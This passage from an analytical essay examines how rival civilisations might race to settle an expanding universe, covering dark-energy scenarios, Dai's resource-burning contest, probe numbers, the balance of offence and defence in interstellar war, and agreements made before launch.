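The universe could also end sooner. In 2022 Cosmin Andrei, Anna Ijjas and Paul Steinhardt found that expansion could stop within about 100 million years without contradicting the observations of the time. If a slow contraction then ended the universe after another billion years, light would reach little more than a billion light-years. With a gap of one part in a billion and a rival 10 light-years away, the slower expander would keep 46% of the territory instead of 2.7%, but the whole territory would have only about 0.03% of the standard volume.

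All of these models rely on an assumed shape for the slope beyond the part that observations can test. Schilling calls a collapse a remote possibility, which seems right. Data that favor changing dark energy don't necessarily favor recollapse, since they also fit models in which the universe expands forever.

**Ever-stronger dark energy** would leave the least territory to reach, but the slower expander would keep its largest share of it. If w stayed at −1.5, expansion would tear apart galaxies, then planets and finally atoms in about 23 billion years. With w = −1.1, this would happen in about 115 billion years, but R would be only 13% below the standard value. A lone expander would again lose 3ε. In the table's example with a rival 10 light-years away, the slower expander wins nearly the same territory as under constant dark energy, about 10 billion light-years across. Its share rises from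 2.7% to 15% because its rival can reach much less.

This future looks the least likely of the four on present evidence. In the fits, w was below −1 in the past but rose above it when space was about three quarters of its present size. García-García and colleagues add that theories in which w always stays below −1 conflict badly with the data.

### Groups that stay together

How much matter stays bound to the Local Group, or to a cluster, depends on its mass. For a mass M, the pull of gravity balances the push of constant dark energy at a distance of

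r = (GM / (Ω_Λ H₀²))^(1/3)

where G is the gravitational constant and Ω_Λ is dark energy's share of the present density, about 0.69. Anything at rest further out drifts away. For a group of 3 trillion solar masses, a typical estimate for the Local Group, r is about 5 million light-years. For a rich cluster of 10¹⁵ solar masses, it is about 36 million. NGC 300 is therefore just too far away to stay with us, and the Virgo cluster, more than 50 million light-years away, will leave as well.

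Inside a bound group, a late expander can lose a galaxy only to a rival, and the distances are too short for a slightly faster rival to gain much. A rival 10 light-years away would have to be more than three parts in a million faster to close off the expander within 3 million light-years. Two factions that valued only the Local Group could therefore tolerate speed gaps thousands of times larger than if they were competing for the whole reachable region.

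Clusters also make the edge of the reachable region uneven. An expander that reaches one galaxy in a cluster just before the cluster passes out of range can settle the rest later, which may be a thousand galaxies or more, but if it arrives slightly too late for the first galaxy, it gets none of them. This doesn't change the average loss from a speed gap, but a real expander near the edge would aim for the clusters first, and it would lose galaxies in groups rather than steadily.

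If dark energy is constant, galaxy groups will eventually drift out of one another's reach. An expander burdened by its values would then be safe in its own groups from any rival that wasn't already there. Fading dark energy would remove that protection, because rivals could eventually travel between any two groups.

### Bringing matter home

An expander that wants its resources in one place could try to move them before they drift out of reach. In 2018 the physicist Dan Hooper proposed that an advanced civilisation would spread quickly, surround the stars it met with energy collectors, and use the stars' own light to drive them back towards its centre. He found that the plan works best for stars of 0.2 to 1 solar mass, because heavier stars burn out too soon and lighter ones shine too weakly to be moved in time. The civilisation could gather stars from perhaps as far as 160 million light-years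 away and so increase its eventual energy supply several thousandfold.

Stars emit enough energy for this, but using it for thrust is difficult. Over 10 billion years the Sun emits enough to accelerate itself to nearly 4% of the speed of light, if all of it became motion. Reflecting the light in one direction would add only about 200 kilometres per second, whereas galaxies 100 million light-years away already recede at about 2,100 kilometres per second. A scheme on Hooper's scale would therefore need to throw matter backwards as well as light, or push against something else, and each star would lose part of its mass on the way.

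Moving the civilisation may be easier than moving the stars. Avi Loeb has suggested moving to a rich cluster, such as Virgo or the more distant Coma cluster, where gravity has already gathered about a thousand times as much matter as the Milky Way contains.

Neither plan increases R, and both concern a tiny part of it. A sphere with a radius of 160 million light-years holds about a millionth of the reachable volume. Gathering stars makes little difference to an expander that values life in distant galaxies for its own sake, but that small sphere may hold most of what matters to one that cares only about what it can use at home. The race for the sphere also ends early. To close it off, a rival starting 10 light-years away would have to be faster by about six parts in 100 million, a hundred times the margin that suffices across the whole reachable region. The expander would still lose badly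 if it carried a stored mind on each 30-gram probe, because that would slow it by about ten times the margin the rival needs.

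## Whether speed is what decides the contest

When two expanders' probes fly almost equally fast, the one that sends more probes can end up with a much larger share. Suppose the faster expander lands one probe near the centre of a galaxy like the Milky Way, with a disc 100,000 light-years across. Its rival's probes are slower by one part in 100,000, so after a flight of a billion light-years they arrive 10,000 years later. But the rival lands a thousand of them, spread evenly over the disc. By then the first expander can have settled at most a circle 10,000 light-years in radius, which is 4% of the disc. If both sides then spread at nearly the speed of light and keep the stars they reach first, the slower expander gets about 95% of the galaxy.

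An expander willing to use up more of its resources can build a larger fleet. A pure expander might therefore make up in numbers for the advantage in speed that the light-speed limit prevents it from having.

### Plenty of probes, or more than the rival

Wei Dai made this argument in the online discussion that also includes the comment apparently by Toby Ord. Dai's opponent appears to be Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt thought the strategy-stealing assumption mostly holds for people who care about the long run, if their AI systems share their goals, because they compete for a nearly fixed stock of resources. Dai answered that the stock isn't fixed if rivals burn part of it to win the rest.

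Greenblatt doubted that burning more resources would win more territory. Greenblatt thought a very small fraction of an expander's resources would be enough to send an "absurd number of probes" at close to top speed, so even rivals who never negotiated would waste little. Greenblatt added that this was only a best guess and could be totally wrong.

Dai first replied with a language model's account of how much energy speed requires. Another participant objected that extra speed eventually gains almost nothing. Dai accepted this and shifted the argument from speed to the number of ships. Once extra speed gains almost nothing, a side can use its resources to build more colony ships, or warships and escorts.

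Sandberg's calculations support Greenblatt's claim about plenty. He works out how many probes the mass of one solar system could launch at γ = 3.7 if the builders can turn matter completely into energy. Divided among the 10²² stars he estimates are in the reachable universe, those probes amount to about 54 million kilograms of craft per star. (This figure follows from the paper's formula, though the paper prints one ten times smaller.) With an ideal braking rocket, that is enough to deliver some 250 million 30-gram replicators to every star.

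Even when both sides have plenty of probes, their relative numbers matter. If all the probes heading for a star are alike and their arrival times vary independently, each is equally likely to land first. A side that sent two thirds of the probes then wins two thirds of the stars. This holds whether the fleets total three probes or three billion, and whether arrival times vary by years or seconds. If each side sends a million probes to every star, either can still double its odds by sending two million instead.

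### Burning one galaxy to win another

Dai illustrated the danger with a small game. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each decides how much of its half to burn on the attempt, and wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending. If A spends c_A and B spends c_B, A ends up with

U_A = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

A should keep raising its spending until the last bit burned wins back only as much as it used up, which happens when

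c_B / (c_A + c_B)² = 1

If both players reason this way, each spends 0.25, half of what it had. They split the second galaxy evenly, and each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If both had spent almost nothing, they would still have split it evenly, and each would have finished with a whole galaxy. Economists call this a Tullock contest and use it to study lobbying, where rivals also waste money competing for a prize that their spending doesn't enlarge.

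Now let B be a pure expander. It has no use for its half of the first galaxy except as fuel, so it spends all 0.5. A's best reply comes from the same condition:

c_A = √0.5 − 0.5 ≈ 0.21

With that spending, A wins about 29% of the second galaxy and finishes with 0.59 of a galaxy in all, compared with 0.75 against a rival like itself. If A copied the pure expander exactly, it would win half of the second galaxy but use up its half of the first, finishing with 0.5, the same as if it had stayed at home. In this game, the strategy-stealing assumption fails even though neither side is faster.

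A does worse if the contest repeats. Suppose the two compete for a long row of galaxies, the pure expander always burns everything it won in the last one, and A always makes the best reply for the current round. A's share of each new galaxy is then 29%, 16%, 8%, 4% and so on, roughly halving every time. After ten rounds, A wins less than a thousandth of each new galaxy. It still owns about 0.62 of a galaxy, nearly all of it close to home, while the pure expander holds almost all of the frontier.

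### When numbers stop mattering

These figures depend on several features of the game, most of all the size of the prize. Dai's players burn up to a whole galaxy between them to win one more. If the prize were instead V galaxies, two equal rivals would each burn V/4, up to the 0.5 galaxies each owns. From V = 2 upwards, both burn everything they own. So does the value-burdened expander against a pure one, because a larger share of so much new territory is worth more than anything it could save. It therefore matches the pure expander and wins half. The waste is small compared with what the players win. The galaxy they burn is one eleventh of all the territory when the prize is 10 galaxies, and a negligible share when the prize is 20 billion.

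Direct flights to every galaxy correspond to a huge prize. A frontier that advances in about 50 stops, for example with waypoints 326 million light-years apart, is closer to Dai's version. Halfway out, each new shell of territory is only about 8% larger than the last, so V is close to 1. If the rivals burned half of each shell to win the next, they would lose nearly half of everything they settled. If they burned all of each shell, only the outermost would remain, with about 6% of the total. The amount the race wastes therefore depends on the number of generations, as the strength of selection does in Hanson's model.

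The game also lets the players burn half a galaxy at will. A frontier colony has to launch long before its stars burn out, so it can collect only a tiny part of their energy as starlight. If no one can use more than a thousandth of a galaxy before the next launch, both kinds of expander use that much. The pure expander's willingness to burn the rest then gives it no advantage, and the two sides split the new galaxy equally. Dai recognized this problem and pointed out that the limit disappears if small black holes can turn stars into energy quickly.

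Position matters as well. In Dai's game, every part of the second galaxy is open to whoever spends more, but if the two sides start from different places, one of them is usually closer to a given site. If two expanders start 10 light-years apart and fly equally fast, one leads the other by up to ten years, depending on the direction. If arrival times vary by about a year, only about a tenth of all galaxies are in doubt, and extra probes can change the outcome only there. Against a pure expander that burns everything, the value-burdened expander then does best by spending nothing extra, giving up the doubtful tenth and keeping the 45% that its position secures.

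| Version of the game | Spending by each of two value-burdened rivals (galaxies) | Best reply to a pure expander (galaxies) | Share of new territory won from the pure expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's original | 0.25 | 0.21 | 29% |
| Prize of ten galaxies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Spending limited to a thousandth of a galaxy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% |
| A tenth of sites in doubt | 0.025 | 0 | 45% |

Starting position gives factions of the same solar system almost no protection in a race against each other. They start at most a few light-hours apart, so if arrival times vary by more than a few hours, any faction could reach a given site first. The problem remains even if probes take few resources, because each faction cares only about having more than the other. Greenblatt's conclusion is therefore safest if a civilisation can't burn stars quickly, or if each launch site can reach far more territory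 than it uses up. The fact that a probe takes few resources isn't enough to establish it.

Sandberg finds that speed uses up very little of the territory reached, because the region an expander must harvest grows slowly with speed. Launching a fixed number of probes faster means harvesting more stars first, but the radius of the harvested region grows only as the cube root of the Lorentz factor, γ^(1/3). One solar system can supply a launch at γ = 2. Raising γ to 10⁸, where the microwave background starts to produce particles in the hull, would multiply the radius by 464 and the number of stars by 100 million. Those stars would be roughly a thousandth of the Milky Way's, and no more than one in ten trillion of those within reach.

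But the formula assumes a fixed number of probes. An expander that sends ten times as many needs ten times as many stars, and the number of probes, unlike their speed, has no upper limit. Sandberg thinks very large fleets would be rational only on routes so dangerous that nearly every probe fails, or in the lottery between rivals who have all reached the speed limit. He gives the chance of winning that lottery as one side's resources divided by the other's, but that can't be right, because two equal sides would both be certain to win. If each side's tickets are proportional to its resources, its chance is its resources divided by the total, which is Dai's formula. Sandberg's low estimate is compatible with Dai's high one because Sandberg's covers resources used for speed and Dai's covers resources used for more probes.

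### Whether first arrivals can keep their galaxies

This spending makes sense only if the winner can keep what it reaches. Sandberg argues that a defender could use a scorched-earth strategy, destroying its resources rather than surrendering them, but he makes an exception for invaders who want something else.

A scorched-earth threat works best against a rival that needs the galaxy for further launches. A rival that enjoys burning galaxies would want the defender to carry it out. An attacker may also reasonably doubt the threat if a value-burdened expander has filled the galaxy with people living good lives, because carrying it out would destroy their homes and perhaps kill them. A pure expander has nothing there that it would miss, so the threat protects its territory better than a value-burdened expander's, unless the value-burdened expander builds machines that will carry out the threat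 whatever happens.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued, on more physical grounds, that defenders have the advantage. In *War in space*, Wiblin goes through the argument for two neighbouring galaxies, each with a civilisation that uses all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent. Only three weapons look feasible.

The first is a laser. If a civilisation could synchronise collectors around stars across its whole galaxy, it might put 10³⁵ watts on a planet-sized target in a neighbouring galaxy. That would blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, without warning. But an attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Planets and structures fixed around stars would still be where the attacker expected, but a habitat that had changed its speed by just one metre per second would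 by then be off its predicted position by about a thousand times the distance from Earth to the Sun.

Missiles can steer towards their targets as they approach, but they travel slower than light, so the defender gets some warning. At 0.9c, a missile from Andromeda would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The warning shrinks quickly at higher speeds.

| Missile speed | γ | Warning from 2.5 million light-years away |
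|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 2.3 | 280,000 years |
| 0.99c | 7.1 | 25,000 years |
| 0.9965c | 12 | 8,700 years |
| 0.99995c | 96 | 140 years |
| 0.9999999985c | 18,000 | 1.4 days |

A missile at the last of these speeds would melt when it hit the gas inside the target galaxy. If missiles must stay within the heat limits for one-metre cubes and rods, a neighbouring galaxy would have between about a century and nine thousand years of warning, which should be ample for a civilisation that is watching.

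Wiblin's main argument is that deflecting a missile takes far less energy than launching it, since a small sideways push makes it miss. How much less depends on the defender's equipment. If a one-tonne missile travelling at 0.99c is a light-year away, making it miss by 10,000 kilometres takes about 7 × 10¹¹ joules of absorbed light, roughly a billionth of the launch energy. If the missile can change its sideways speed by a kilometre per second to steer back, the defender needs a few millionths of the launch energy.

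However, those figures include only the light that hits the missile. At a distance of one light-year, a laser with a mirror one kilometre wide spreads its beam over a spot about 10,000 kilometres across. Nearly all the light would miss a missile one metre wide, and the defender would use about 100,000 times the missile's launch energy. The defender would have to build far larger mirrors or wait for the missile to come closer. Wiblin's civilisations could presumably build such mirrors, since hitting a planet in the next galaxy takes a mirror, or an array that acts as one, about two million kilometres across, but a newly landed colony could not. Wiblin also suggests seeding the likely routes with dust, which would slow incoming missiles and make them easy to see.

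An invasion fleet has the hardest task because it must stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge, who says that the ships have to carry their braking fuel and that their exhaust points straight at the defenders, possibly for thousands of years. Magnetic sails would also reveal the fleet, because their drag heats the surrounding gas and makes it glow in every direction. Wiblin adds that the survivors would face the industry of a whole galaxy, with their own supplies millions of light-years behind them.

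A small self-replicating probe is a more plausible invader than a fleet. Slowing a 30-gram replicator from 0.99c to a stop with an antimatter rocket releases about 3 × 10¹⁷ joules, as much energy as the Sun emits in less than a billionth of a second. Defenders might not notice that among hundreds of billions of stars. Wiblin considers hidden replicators ideal for an attacker. Wiblin also thinks a defender could find and destroy them with a galaxy-wide monitoring system, but that system would have to work almost perfectly even under heavy bombardment.

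### Who gets time to prepare

The case for the defence assumes a civilisation that has already spread through its galaxy and taken precautions. Wiblin recommends drawing hydrogen out of the stars and sharing it among billions of habitats on random, shifting orbits. These habitats would use energy somewhat less efficiently than collectors built around stars, so a value-burdened expander that wanted as many good lives as possible would have to give up some of them for safety for as long as it had dangerous neighbours.

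An expander whose first probe has just landed has none of these defences. If a rival arrives a thousand years later, the first expander can control at most a circle 1,000 light-years in radius, or 0.04% of a disc like the Milky Way's. The two sides then fight over the rest on nearly equal terms. Wiblin concludes that "Whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it", but grabbing a galaxy in this sense means settling all of it, which takes at least tens of thousands of years. Until then, numbers and local growth could matter much more than which side landed first.

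The balance also changes with distance. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says that spreading out makes people safer, because someone on Mars would have months to move away from an approaching missile. In Earth orbit, where everything is close together and moving fast, lasers, missiles and debris would be a terrible danger. He expects war to be likely on some scales and unlikely on others, and calls the overall picture "very unclear". He thinks the universe looks peaceful at the largest scale, since its parts are drifting out of each other's reach.

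Factions of one civilisation would start the race where they could most easily attack each other. A faction that destroyed its rival's launchers before the first probes left would win everything, no matter how good either side's probes were. Even a slightly slower faction would have a motive for such an attack, because it would otherwise lose nearly every galaxy. Attacking after the probes had left would gain little.

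*Colder War* is gloomier about defence between stars, where a solar system may not see a ship travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light until too late. It quotes a character in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Shadow* who notes that an interstellar fleet has no supply lines to protect, because it must carry everything with it. Wiblin treats the same isolation as a weakness. Both could be right, since a fleet that can build what it needs from asteroids doesn't depend on home but starts with much less industry than the defenders. The defenders also lose some of their usual advantages, because empty space offers no high ground and few places to hide.

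A defender's advantage is also a ratio, so a large enough attacker can overcome it. If defence takes a thousandth of the resources that attack does, one galaxy can hold off a few hundred equally rich neighbours but not an empire of 100,000 galaxies that sends everything at once. An expander that had fallen far behind would face rivals of that size. Attacking it could still be wasteful, since the empire would use up far more than one galaxy's resources to win one galaxy. This protects the slower expander from a rival that weighs its losses against its gains, but a pure expander weighs them only while it has other places to go.

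### What an 80% chance of defence would mean

In the comments on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, one reader gave perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, in the sense that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them. The reader concluded that leaving locusts completely unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's value. Distance makes attacks slow and resource-intensive, the reader argued, so the first arrival can stay reasonably safe by devoting a small fraction of its resources to defence. The reader's main doubt was that the most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge quickly. Defence would then require a larger sacrifice, because the defender would have to do without those structures.

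The step from 80% to a loss of 20% omits the territory that the locusts reach first, which strong defences would also protect. If they launched a tenth of all probes and everyone flew equally fast, they would keep about a tenth of the territory even if nobody could ever dislodge them, so the expected loss would be nearer 28%. If they started from the same place as everyone else and were slightly faster, they could take almost everything without a fight, and good defences would make that permanent.

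The same reader set aside attacks that destroy resources without capturing them. The worst is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would start at one point and spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. The reader put the chance that someone in our universe could trigger it at about 40%. If it is possible, a group with only a little territory could destroy everything within its reachable region, and no military defense could stop it. In the interview, Sandberg says even this would be a local problem, because the expansion of space would carry distant regions out of its way. The affected region could still be a sphere 16.6 billion light-years in radius.

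### Agreements before departure

In Dai's original game, two value-burdened rivals could each finish with a whole galaxy instead of three quarters if they agreed not to burn anything. They would have to agree before they leave, while they can still watch each other. They could divide the sky into sectors, limit the number of probes and inspect each other's launchers. A single shared fleet, with instructions that assign each galaxy to one side, would be safer because neither side would have a separate fleet to enlarge in secret.

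Agreeing on rules before launch matters even if defence is strong. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk points out that nobody may ever be able to undo a launch. Branches of one civilisation that drift apart could destroy each other if attack is easy. If defence is easy, a branch that creates terrible suffering could continue forever because no outside force could stop it. A race to launch first makes it harder to agree on rules in time.

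Greenblatt expected negotiation to be fairly easy, since few of the likely parties would have locust-like values. Dai replied that easy negotiation doesn't guarantee fair terms, and illustrated this with another game. Player A scores 3 for winning, 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose. Player B scores 3 for winning and 0 otherwise. A moves first, and can surrender, pass a button to B, or press the button, which gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

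B would press, because 60% is better than 50%, and A knows this. For A, pressing is worth 1.8 on average, passing is worth 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B gets everything and nobody runs any risk. A loses because it would rather see a rival win than see everything destroyed, while B doesn't mind the danger. A value-burdened expander that would be sorry to see any galaxy ruined is in A's position.

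A should surrender only if it values B's victory at more than 1.8. If B is a pure expander whose victory is worth nothing to A, A should press the button itself and accept a 40% chance that both lose. An expander that cares about its rival's success is easy to exploit, but if neither side cares, they are more likely to destroy what they are competing for.

Sharing territory equally may not be the best bargain either. Dai mentioned that the value of resources could grow faster than their quantity. A civilisation that computes for long enough needs somewhere to put its entropy, and a black hole can absorb entropy in proportion to the square of its mass. If value grew as the square of mass, two rivals with half each would together have only half of what one owner would get from the whole, so each would do better on average by tossing a coin for everything. This applies only to matter they could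 bring together, so it might affect how they divide the Local Group but not distant galaxies.

A pure expander has reason to accept a deal and then break it. In Dai's two-galaxy game, without a deal, the pure expander wins about 71% of the second galaxy and the value-burdened expander finishes with 0.59 of a galaxy. If they agree that the pure expander will get 75% and neither side will burn anything, both do better, and the value-burdened expander finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. But the pure expander can take the whole second galaxy by secretly launching everything it has, and it loses nothing it values by burning the fuel.

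An ordinary rival could also gain by cheating, but it would lose more if the deal collapsed. Its holdings would fall from a whole galaxy to three quarters of one, while the pure expander's share would fall only from 75% to 71%. The threat of a return to open competition therefore does little to deter the pure expander, and the agreement lasts only as long as someone can physically stop the expander from launching. Even if the pure expander keeps the agreement, it grows stronger, because it can use its 75% of the second galaxy as fuel in the contest for the third.
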